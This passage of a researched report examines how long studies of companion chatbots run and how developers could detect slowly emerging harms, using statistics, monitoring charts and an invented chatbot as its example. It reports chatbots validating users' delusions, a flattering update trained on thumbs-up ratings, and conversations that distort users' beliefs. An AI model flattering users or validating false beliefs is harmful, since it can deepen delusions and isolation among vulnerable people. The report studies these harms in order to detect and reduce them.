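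Overall, these trials should reduce fears that a few minutes a day with a chatbot makes the average adult unhappy within a month. They do little to rule out rare harms. About 1,800 people completed Kirk's four-week trial. Even if none of them had developed a delusion, the trial could show with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate was below one in 600. Among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, that rate would mean 1.5 million cases. The real number could be a tiny fraction of that, but a trial of this size could not show it.

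### Two surveys that lasted a year

Little research covers the months after the fourth week of use. Mitchell and colleagues list a 12-week study by Skjuve and colleagues (2023), which measured intimacy and how much personal information people disclosed. The study was published a year before GPT-4o was released. Feelings of closeness in the third month show that a bond can last, but not whether it makes someone's life worse.

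In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed adults in four Western countries for 12 months. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys and 979 answered all of them. People who increased their social use of chatbots felt more emotionally isolated later. The influence also seemed to run the other way, since people who felt less connected to others later used chatbots more.

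The result depends on the measure. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question and social connection with a broader, more stable measure. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline in social connection. Isolation may respond sooner than connection, or the single question may have picked up passing moods. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

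The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that emotional isolation increased four months after chatbot use did. Four months was also the period each survey asked about, so the figure reflects the study's timetable. Someone who became lonelier two weeks after a change in use would show up in the same survey as someone who became lonelier after three months.

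*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to still do so at the second, when heavier use was associated with lower wellbeing. The indirect association between early use and later wellbeing, through continued use, was small. Early use one standard deviation above average corresponded to wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower. Early use had no significant direct association with later wellbeing.

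Heavy users at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person, which is consistent with chatbots displacing friends. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the link between heavy use and lower wellbeing to this difference, but by their own estimates it accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the link, and the remainder was not statistically significant. They asked about time in person only at the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use rose before social life shrank. A person who moved to a new city, lost touch with friends and then turned to Character.AI would fit the pattern equally well.

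The survey also began too late to measure how long harms take to appear. Zhang and colleagues recruited people who had already used the platform for more than a month, and about half had used it for more than a year. Anyone who became unwell in the second week and stopped using it could not take part. A 12-month gap between surveys therefore covers 12 months of use by established users, who may have started years earlier.

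Nearly 63 percent of the original participants did not return, mostly because 60 percent of the original sample were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. But heavy users were less likely to return than light users, and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return than those with lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their calculations for such differences, but this cannot show what happened to the people who left. Participants may also have used many versions of Character.AI over the 12 months, and because the researchers had no access to the company's internal changes, they cannot attribute an effect to any particular version.

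### Timing in 185 reports of harm

The surveys and trials cover hardly any severe cases, so researchers have had to rely on people who come forward to study them. The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbots, collected accounts through a form on its website between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

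Raters with clinical experience found delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. More than half of all the reports described social isolation, 39 described a hospital admission, and four described a death by suicide. Nobody verified the diagnoses, and the raters agreed only moderately on which reports described delusions.

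Among the 64 reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, and half fell between five and 24 months. These figures measure how long people had used a chatbot, not how long the harm took to appear. Someone who planned meals with a chatbot for 11 months and then developed a delusion in three weeks could report 12 months of use. So could someone whose trouble began in the first week and continued for the rest of the year.

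The time before harm began can't be reliably estimated by subtracting the median length of symptoms (four months) from the median length of use, which would give eight months, because the two figures describe mostly different people. Of the 64 answers about length of use, 59 came from the people affected, while 67 of the 84 answers about symptoms came from someone else. At most 22 reports could have contained both answers. The form for relatives and friends had a question about when the harm happened but none about when the person had started using the chatbot.

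Even four months may underestimate how long symptoms last, because in 30 reports the symptoms were still continuing. Stated durations varied widely, with half between six weeks and nine months.

Onset dates were available for 86 reports, and most fell in the second and third quarters of 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic update and ChatGPT's memory across conversations in April, but add that the cluster may simply reflect growing use of chatbots.

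The period when the form was open could have produced much the same cluster. If everyone had reported a harm exactly four months after it began, a form open from 7 August to 2 February would have collected harms that began between 7 April and 2 October, almost exactly the second and third quarters. Real reporting delays vary, and Morrin and colleagues did not measure them, so the reported start dates cannot establish that harms became more common in the spring of 2025 or less common in the winter.

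The reports contain better evidence about who notices harm. Of the reports people made about someone else, 60 percent described a loss of insight, meaning that the affected person could not recognise a belief as part of an illness, compared with 22 percent of first-hand reports. This may be because people write in about others only when the case is more severe, but we would also expect this difference if people rarely report a delusion while they are experiencing it.

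A self-selected sample like this cannot give a rate of harm per user. People completed the form because they already believed a chatbot had caused harm, and the form did not collect comparable accounts from people who used a chatbot for a year without trouble. The reports also cannot show that a chatbot caused a particular illness. Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 52 already had a psychiatric diagnosis. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and call for studies that follow people forward in time.

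### Which effects each study was long enough to detect

| Study | Time observed | Effects it could have detected | Effects beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One conversation | Immediate changes in judgement | Whether those changes last |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One week | Relief after each use | Lasting changes in loneliness |
| Li and colleagues | Two weeks | Early differences between chatbot and human company | Effects of a habit that lasts for months |
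| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Moderate or large average changes in social life | Small average changes and slower ones |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Small shifts in attitudes to friends and family | Gradual withdrawal from them |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Average differences between types of chatbot use | The effect of using any chatbot compared with none |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Fading appeal, early attachment and small average changes in health | Rare crises and attachment after the first month |
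| Skjuve and colleagues | 12 weeks | Growth of intimacy and disclosure | Later consequences of the bond |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | Changes between surveys | The order of events between two surveys |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months between two surveys | Links between continued use and wellbeing | Time from first use to onset, and cause |
| Morrin and colleagues | No follow-up | Kinds of severe harm that people report | Latency, frequency and cause |

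None of the randomised trials that measured mental health lasted longer than four weeks, so it is unknown what happens to the same effects in the third month or the twelfth. Extending the existing trends does not help much. If sadness at the end of conversations kept rising by 1.9 points per week, it would pass the top of its 100-point scale within a year, so it must level off or fall at some point, and four weeks of data cannot show when. The social dissatisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found could fade as people get used to the chatbot, or it could be the start of a withdrawal that takes half a year.

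Measuring how long a serious harm takes to appear requires the dates of a person's first exposure and of the harm's onset. The first date can be hard to define when the product keeps changing. Joe Ceccanti, whose widow sued OpenAI, had reportedly used ChatGPT for years before he became convinced that it was conscious. If ChatGPT did contribute, the delay could have been about two years counting from his first conversation, but only weeks from the version or feature that affected him.

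## What can frequent reviews detect, and what do they miss?

A developer that reviews its chatbot every two weeks will find a sudden fault sooner than one that reviews it twice a year. Whether it also finds a harm that takes six months to develop depends mostly on how long it has followed its users and what it compares them with.

### The case for short intervals

In *Agile AI governance*, an article for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in January 2026, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga argue that the most serious operational risks emerge after deployment, as systems adapt or interact with other systems. They want continuous oversight to replace periodic audits. This is reasonable, because an audit in March reveals little about a product that its developer has changed six times by June. They expect continuous monitoring to catch problems such as biased outputs, spikes in toxic language,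 data leaks and unexpected autonomous behaviour. A monitor can find most of these in the system's outputs as soon as they occur. They also claim that organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer deployment delays, but give no figures. Banifatemi works for Cognizant, a technology company whose monitoring product is one of the article's examples.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) makes a related argument for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and learning from their use. OpenAI expects AI to improve gradually, so it treats each system as a source of lessons for the next, and it believes that real use reveals threats that theory alone would miss. This works if the developer learns those lessons before committing to the next system. A developer that releases a version every fortnight can learn of a crash within the hour, but will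 be 13 versions further on by the time it can learn of a dependence that takes six months to form.

OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, and now presents that caution as part of an older philosophy. Fortune (2025) reports that Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disputes this account. He says the GPT-2 launch was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. If he is right, a developer can learn from deployment and still wait between steps.

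More frequent reviews shorten the time a sudden fault goes unexamined. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two reviews, it lasts on average half the interval before anyone examines it. For example, if a fault in Juniper, the invented companion chatbot, breaks a link to a crisis line that 10,000 users a day try to open, the link fails about 140,000 times before the team looks if reviews are 28 days apart, and about 70,000 times if they are 14 days apart. A repair that takes a day adds 10,000 failures in either case. The timing of reviews matters too. If the team always met the day before a release, a fault in that release would go unexamined for almost the whole interval.

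Automated checks can reduce the wait to seconds. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes two canary releases at Netflix. In one, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test flagged it after about 11 seconds. In the other, videos took longer to start, and the test flagged this after about 65 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The new method was fast because Netflix learns immediately whether a video has started, and very many people press play every minute.

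Lindon and colleagues also found that comparing averages was not enough. Two versions can have the same average starting delay while one makes a few viewers wait far longer, so their test compares the whole distribution of delays. The same precaution makes sense for a chatbot, because Juniper's average session could stay at 20 minutes while a few hundred people went from two hours a day to six.

### Why follow-up limits the detection of delayed harm

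Suppose that a trait in Juniper will eventually harm some of its users, and that their latency follows an exponential distribution with a mean of six months. This means that someone who is going to be harmed has the same chance of onset in any given week, however long they have already used Juniper. The six months is an invented figure, because nobody has measured the real one. (The Human Line Project's median of 12 months is a length of use, not a latency.)

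If all these users start on the same day, the share whose harm has begun after t months is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/6).

If they join at an even rate over the t months, many of them have had only a short exposure. The share is then the average of F over all the exposures from zero to t:

A(t) = 1 − (6/t)(1 − e^(−t/6)).

Assuming a constant chance of onset is generous, since it lets some harm appear on the first day. A harm might instead need two stages. For example, a user might come to prefer Juniper to his friends after three months on average, and his friendships might lapse after another three. The mean is still six months, but if everyone starts together, the share of harms that have appeared after t months becomes 1 − e^(−t/3)(1 + t/3).

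| Time since the trait appeared | One stage, everyone starts together | One stage, users join evenly | Two stages, everyone starts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Three months | 39% | 21% | 26% |
| Twelve months | 86% | 57% | 91% |

Meeting more often would not change any figure in this table. A team that meets every day for the first half-month can find at most 8 percent of the eventual cases, the same as a team that meets once at the end. Moving from monthly to weekly reviews cuts the average wait for a meeting from about 15 days to three or four. Even if every user reported the harm immediately, the team would learn of an average case around day 186 instead of day 198.

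A large user base can help, but how much depends on how the delay before harm varies among users. Suppose a million people start using Juniper on the same day, the trait will eventually harm 1,000 of them, and 200 of the million would have similar trouble in any half-month anyway. That background count typically varies by about 14 (the square root of 200). If the harm has one stage, the first half-month brings about 80 extra cases, which the team could hardly miss. If it has two stages, the first half-month brings only about 12, which is within the typical variation. After three months, the two-stage harm has produced about 264 extra cases, against a typical variation of about 35, and is obvious. A developer with a huge user base might detect some slow harms early, but it can't know in advance which ones.

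Advocates of frequent review can reasonably reply that a fortnightly review can use more than a fortnight of data. In March, Juniper's team could examine everyone who joined the previous March. By then, 86 percent of the one-stage harm would have appeared. Two weeks later, the team could do the same for the next cohort. A team can therefore choose a short review interval without shortening the follow-up.

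The reply is correct, so short cycles do not by themselves prevent a developer from finding slow harms. But the year-old cohort began with a year-old version, and the team also has to decide about the version it released two weeks ago. It has only two weeks of follow-up on that version, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence of safety.

Medicine has the same difficulty. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) discusses a blood test for cancer that the company GRAIL was evaluating. To check the test, GRAIL compared its result with a doctor's diagnosis within the next 30 months. If the company changed its prediction algorithm after approval, it could take more than two years to find out whether the change helped. The test result may also change what patients and doctors do in the meantime, which makes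 the comparison harder.

### Comparisons with the previous version

Suppose that 20 percent of Juniper's replies flatter the user, and the developer blocks any version that is more than 5 percent worse than the one before. If each new version flatters 2 percent more often than the last, the share rises from 20 percent to 20.4 percent, then to 20.8 percent, and every version passes. After 12 versions the share is 25.4 percent, 27 percent above where it started (1.02^12 ≈ 1.27). If the developer had compared each version with the original instead, it would have blocked the third, the first to exceed the original by more than 5 percent.

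Better statistics do not solve this problem if each release is still compared only with the one before it. Lindon and colleagues' method lets engineers end a canary release once they are confident that any difference between the versions is too small to matter. This is sensible for a single release, but if engineers allow the same small difference every time, the losses can add up. Lindon and colleagues mention a strong concern at Netflix about this kind of accumulation.

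Researchers who study drug trials call the problem bio-creep. A company shows that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, then another company shows the same for a third drug compared with the second. After several rounds, the approved drug may be much worse than the first. Feng and colleagues simulated the same process for medical software that classifies patients as sick or healthy. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could lose up to five percentage points on one measure if it improved on the other.

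In one simulation, the updates gradually got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. A rule that compared each update only with the version in use approved about nine updates over 200 steps. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, and specificity fell by almost as much. A rule that compared each update with the original version kept sensitivity at 0.779.

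But a fixed baseline can become too easy to beat. In another simulation, the updates improved for 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved. The original version had a sensitivity of about 0.70, so once the software was well above that level, the fixed-baseline rule approved updates that lost much of the gain. Its final sensitivity was 0.749, compared with 0.801 for the rule that used the current version as its baseline. A developer that compared every Juniper release only with a poor version from 2024 would have the same problem.

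Feng and colleagues propose approving an update only if it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far. In their simulations, this rule ended at 0.778 when the updates were deteriorating and 0.799 when they rose and fell, nearly as well as the better of the simple rules in each case. But it approves good updates more slowly. When every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.753 with this rule and 0.771 with the rule that compares updates only with the current version.

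These results come from simulations in which the patients stayed the same over time. When the ranking of the versions kept changing with the data, the strict rule also approved bad updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that existing procedures control errors only if the data keep the same distribution. A chatbot's users probably do not meet that condition, since students arrive in September and people change how they write as they get used to the product. The developer should therefore keep a fixed set of test conversations as well as watching live traffic. Feng and colleagues also doubt that an automatic rule can control errors indefinitely without blocking too many good updates. They suggest that human experts might do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

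### Which version caused the harm?

Users of a frequently updated chatbot rarely use one version for long. GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, and Juniper has 26 releases a year.

Consider a user who joined Juniper on 1 March and whose harm began on 10 May. By then she had used five versions. If the safety team blames the version she was using just before the harm began, the 26 April release, it will restore the 12 April release. That will not help, because the 1 March release introduced the trait that discouraged her from seeing friends, and every later version has kept it.

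An ordinary A/B test will not answer the question either. Suppose the developer gave the 1 March version to a random half of its users and, after a successful week, to the other half as well. By 10 May, one group has had the trait for ten weeks and the other for nine, so any difference in their friendships reflects only one extra week of exposure. The developer had an unexposed comparison group only in the first week of March, before the harm could appear.

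Analysts can try to estimate the effect afterwards by counting how many weeks each person spent on each version. This works only if people's histories differ for reasons unrelated to their health. When the developer moves everyone to a new version on the same day, people who joined at the same time have used the same versions. A person who joined in January has a different history from one who joined in March, but has also used Juniper for two months longer and talked to it through the winter. The analyst cannot easily separate the effect of the version from the effects of length of use and time of year. A holdback group, whose members keep an old version for months, would make the comparison possible.

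Asking about a trait is often more useful than asking about a version. If the team has tested every release for flattery, it can estimate how much flattery each user has received and check whether the people who received more did worse later. The answer would also apply to future versions. But if later releases are more flattering and have better memory, almost everyone who received more flattery also used a version with better memory, and the team will not be able to tell from the data which one mattered.

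### When harmed users leave the data

People who use a product less, or stop using it, provide less evidence about how it affected them. Mitchell and colleagues list dropout as a weakness of controlled trials, which ask people to take part on a schedule for weeks. Company logs don't require a schedule, but they still contain no new data on people who leave. Someone who enters hospital and someone who gets bored with the chatbot look the same in the logs, because both stop writing.

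Suppose 1,000 people join Juniper and it harms 100 of them. By the sixth month, 60 of the harmed users have left, along with 180 of the other 900. The team surveys the 760 who remain and finds that 40 have been harmed, or about 5 percent, when Juniper actually harmed 10 percent of the people who joined. The average wellbeing of active users may even rise over the six months, because the people doing worst have left.

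Dependence can create the opposite error. If 100 of the 1,000 users become dependent and only ten of them leave, while half of the other 900 lose interest and leave, the team finds 90 dependent users among the 540 who remain. That is about 17 percent, when the true figure is again 10 percent. Because the error can go in either direction, the team can't correct its result by always adjusting it upward, and needs to know who left and why.

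The minimum precaution is to count everyone who started using the system. In the example where harmed users left early, the team knows of 40 cases among the 1,000 original users and knows nothing about 240 people. The true rate could be from 4 percent, if none of the 240 was harmed, to 28 percent, if all of them were. This range reflects what the team knows, but it is too wide to support most decisions. The team can narrow it by contacting even a modest random sample of the people who left. Outside researchers usually cannot do this because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, private companies own most of the long-term data on ordinary chatbot use.

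### How repeated testing raises false alarms

Researchers often call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. A team that tests a harmless product once by this standard has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If it tests fresh, independent data at each of 26 fortnightly reviews, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − 0.95^26, or about 74 percent. If it checks 20 measures at each review, it runs 520 tests a year and should expect about 26 false alarms.

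Repeated looks at the same growing body of data raise fewer false alarms than independent tests do, because each look shares most of its data with the one before. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the chance of a false alarm when researchers keep applying a 5 percent test to a trial as patients accumulate. The chance is 14 percent with five looks, 19 percent with ten, 25 percent with 20 and 32 percent with 50. A team that looked 26 times would still have a false-alarm rate about five times the rate it intended.

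Lindon and colleagues observed developers at Netflix repeating a test designed for a single use, in the hope of finding faults early. The resulting false alarms could erode trust in canary testing and send people looking for faults that did not exist. For slow harms, the loss of trust may do more damage than the wasted searches, because a safety team that has investigated several false alarms may set its threshold so high that it misses a real harm.

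Clinical trials handle repeated looks at the data with group-sequential limits. The researchers decide in advance how many times they will look and require stronger evidence at each look, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at about 5 percent. The limits apply to the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatments do not differ. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares three well-known sets of limits for a trial with five equally spaced looks.

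| Method | p-value needed at the first four looks | p-value needed at the final look |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | Below about 0.016 each time | Below about 0.016 |
| Peto | Below 0.001 each time | Below 0.05 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | Very strict at first, then less so | Below about 0.04 |

The O'Brien–Fleming limits suit a slow harm fairly well. Little of the harm can have appeared by the early looks, so researchers lose little by being strict then, and they keep almost the full strength of the test for the end. But an early result must be extreme before they stop. If the possible harm is severe, a developer could reasonably accept more false alarms to stop sooner. A method called alpha-spending is more flexible because researchers can space their looks unevenly and tie the limits to how much outcome data they have collected. Juniper's team could use very little of its 5 percent in the first month,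 when few users have had enough exposure.

Lindon and colleagues use a stricter method that controls the false-alarm rate even if engineers check the results after every observation. By their formulas, after 1,000 observations the margin of error is about twice as wide as for a test that engineers use only once. Netflix collects observations so quickly that this hardly matters, but it would matter to a safety team that hears of three serious cases a month. People's habits may also change during a long test, and Lindon and colleagues are unsure how much this would weaken the guarantee on false alarms for events that arrive slowly.

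All these limits depend on the researchers keeping two groups separate until the end. If the developer gives everyone the new version after a week, the researchers will have no comparison group after that, even if the limits at the fifth look are correct.

### Adding up small changes with a cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart detects gradual change by keeping a running total of how far each reading exceeds a target. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), Page introduced it in 1954, and it became a standard tool for monitoring industrial and other processes. Each new reading changes the total as follows:

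new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + reading − target − allowance).

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up in the total, and the floor of zero stops a run of good readings from hiding later bad ones. The chart's user raises an alarm when the total passes a decision limit. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook on quality control, recommends an allowance of half the change to be detected quickly. Its examples use a decision limit of five standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of the readings).

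Juniper's team tests every release on the same set of conversations and records the percentage of flattering replies. The target is 20 percent and the standard deviation is two points. The team wants to detect a rise of two points, so it sets the allowance at one point and the decision limit at ten points.

| Version | Flattering replies (%) | Reading minus target and allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
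| 1 | 19 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 22 | +1 | 3 |
| 7 | 24 | +3 | 6 |
| 8 | 23 | +2 | 8 |
| 9 | 25 | +4 | 12 |

The total passes ten at version 9, so the team raises an alarm. An ordinary control chart looks at each reading separately and usually sets its upper limit three standard deviations above the target. Here that limit would be 26 percent. No reading exceeded it, and no version was more than three points worse than the one before. The total was last at zero after version 4, so version 5 is a sensible place to start looking for the cause.

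The textbook gives the average number of readings before each kind of chart signals a change, when the chart is set up to detect both increases and decreases.

| Size of the change | Ordinary chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| No change (false alarm) | 370 readings | 465 readings |
| Half a standard deviation | 155 | 38 |
| One standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| Three standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

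The cumulative-sum chart detects small changes about four times faster than the ordinary chart and raises fewer false alarms, but the ordinary chart is slightly faster for large changes. The textbook notes that people therefore often run both at once.

With one reading per fortnight, though, 38 readings take almost a year and a half. The team could detect the rise sooner by running the test conversations every day, or by using many more of them per reading, so that each reading varies less and the same rise in flattery amounts to more standard deviations. This is possible because flattery is a property of the model's replies, and the team can generate as many replies as it likes, but it can't generate data on six months of someone's life that way.

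There is still little evidence that these charts work on deployed AI. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) used one to look for a gradual return of bias across versions of several models, but the drift was simulated, and the paper describes the exercise as a proof of concept. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports that the method quickly detected lasting drops in the performance of breast cancer detection software, but those changes were also simulated. In both cases the researchers knew what they were looking for. If Juniper's team charts flattery while the real problem is that new versions discourage people from seeing friends, the chart won't show the problem.

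A team can also chart the harm itself. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a version that hospitals use to monitor surgeons, in which each patient either has a bad outcome or does not. Suppose Juniper's team considers a harm rate of one user in 1,000 normal and wants to detect a rate of two in 1,000. Each harmed user then adds log(0.002/0.001), or about 0.69, to the total. Each unharmed user adds log(0.998/0.999), or about −0.001, so it takes about 690 of them to offset one harmed user.

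If the team records people as unharmed after two weeks, it will include many whose harm has not yet begun, and as the product grows, new users will keep the overall harm rate near zero. The team should instead count each person at the same point, for example six months after joining, and include those who have left. The first results would then arrive six months after launch, and each fortnightly review after that would add new ones.

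## Which signals warn early, and how reliable are they?

Juniper's safety team may have to decide in the second month about a harm that will not be clear until the sixth. Until then, the team relies on early signals, which are measurements available soon after exposure that may predict later harm. The fastest signals measure what users like and what the model writes. Signals about what has happened to a person arrive much later and often go to someone other than the developer.

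| Signal | What it measures | Rough delay | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and usage | Whether people like the replies and how much they use the product | Seconds to days | The developer |
| Automated classification | Signs of distress, delusion or dependence in real conversations | Hours to days | The developer |
| Simulated long conversations | How a model behaves in a staged situation | Hours to days, even before release | Anyone with access to the model |
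| User surveys | How people feel and how they spend their time | Weeks to months | Whoever runs the survey |
| Complaints and incident reports | Harm that someone has noticed and blamed on the system | Weeks to years | The developer, lawyers, journalists and support groups |
| Clinical records | Diagnoses, treatment and hospital admissions | Months or more | Health services |

A signal's delay is the time between the event it records and the signal's arrival. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds of a flattering reply, but any harm from that reply may come months later.

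### Ratings and usage

Ratings cost almost nothing to collect and arrive while a release is still under way. OpenAI trained its April 2025 update partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the update showed how ratings can mislead a launch decision. Research on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggests that the problem goes beyond that update.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which the user hands moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. For example, a chatbot might agree that the government is plotting against someone, or write every message in a courtship. For all three kinds, rated conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation.

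Ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their own values, as when a user sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Someone who has come to believe in a plot may be grateful for the help, unlike someone who regrets a message and knows that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, so the comparison does not prove that people prefer to be misled.

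They also tested a preference model, a program used in training that predicts which replies people will like. They had it choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked at random, so it neither corrected the problem nor amplified it as raw ratings might have.

Usage data have a different weakness, which is that they don't show why someone is using the app. A student who talks to Juniper for four hours a day before an exam and a man who does so because he has stopped seeing his friends look the same in session-length data. Combining usage data with ratings might help. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, so Juniper's team could look for users whose time in the app rises as their ratings fall. Nobody has tested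 whether this pattern predicts harm, and most users rarely rate anything. Outside researchers can look for it only if the developer shares its logs.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In automated classification, a program, usually a language model with written instructions, reads each conversation and marks signs of a problem, so users don't need to rate or report anything. In October 2025, OpenAI used such methods to estimate the share of users who showed signs of each of three problems in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

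| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added. They count people who showed possible signs, not people with a diagnosis or people whom ChatGPT had harmed. OpenAI called the figures initial and warned that they might change materially as its methods and users changed. The following year, a paper on testing chatbots still cited the figure of 1.2 million users with a suicide plan or intent (Bentley, 2026).

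A single estimate cannot warn of anything. For a review, the useful question is whether the share has risen since the last version. Suppose that a team gives two versions to separate groups and wants to detect a rise of 20 percent, from 0.07 percent of users to 0.084 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real rise (80 percent power). The number of people it needs in each group is

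n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.0007 and p₂ is 0.00084. This gives about 616,000 people per group.

ChatGPT has enough users to fill both groups many times over, but a companion app with 200,000 users could not fill even one. If the app's developer put 50,000 people in each group, it could reliably detect only rises of about 80 percent or more. Small products may therefore have no usable early signal for rare problems, even if they harm users at a higher rate than large ones.

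### When most alarms are false

The calculation above assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it has 90 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity. Among a million users, 700 have real signs of psychosis or mania. The classifier flags 630 of them and misses 70. It also flags about 999 of the 999,300 users without such signs. Only 630 of the roughly 1,629 flagged users, or about 39 percent, have real signs.

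OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing the task to screening for a rare disease. Its post gives no sensitivity or specificity for its own classifiers, and the published figures for research classifiers are much lower than those in this example. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that a classifier of delusion-related language agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 80 percent, and 0.07 percent of the population screened had real signs, about one alarm in 360 would be right. The classifier could still be useful for comparing conversations that researchers had already selected.

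Classifier errors also distort trends. In the example, the classifier flags 0.163 percent of users, more than twice the true share. If the true share rose by 20 percent, the flagged share would rise only to 0.176 percent, and the team would need about 1.7 million people per group to detect the increase. A fall in specificity from 99.9 to 99.887 percent would produce the same increase even if users had not changed. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones for this kind of reason. A team that improves its classifier between two reviews should run the old and new versions on the same conversations before concluding that users have changed.

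Human reviewers can sort true alarms from false ones, but they add a delay. If Juniper has a million weekly users, its reviewers receive 1,629 alarms a week, which take about 272 hours to read at ten minutes each. Six reviewers working 40 hours a week can clear 1,440 alarms, so the backlog grows by 189 a week and reaches about 4,900 after half a year. An alarm that the classifier raised within the hour then waits more than three weeks for a reviewer. One more reviewer would stop the backlog from growing. At ChatGPT's size in October 2025, the same assumptions would produce 1.3 million alarms a week and require about 5,400 reviewers.

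A sensible team would read the most urgent conversations first, to protect people in immediate danger. Conversations that suggest a slow harm would then go to the back of the queue, because none of them looks urgent by itself, and nobody would read them if the queue never cleared.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues used language models to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 without having the developer's staff read private conversations. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, attachment, dependence, and treating the chatbot as an authority. Models then summarised groups of similar conversations, so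 the researchers could read about common patterns instead of individual users.

Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The researchers also looked for signs of harm that had already occurred. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018 percent. They regard these figures as lower bounds because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

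The overall averages hide large differences between subjects. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. A developer that monitors only the overall average could miss a serious deterioration in personal conversations if coding use grew at the same time.

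The classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of the human ratings more than 95 percent of the time. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts a "moderate" rating as agreement when a person chose "severe". The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues therefore do not present their rates as precise.

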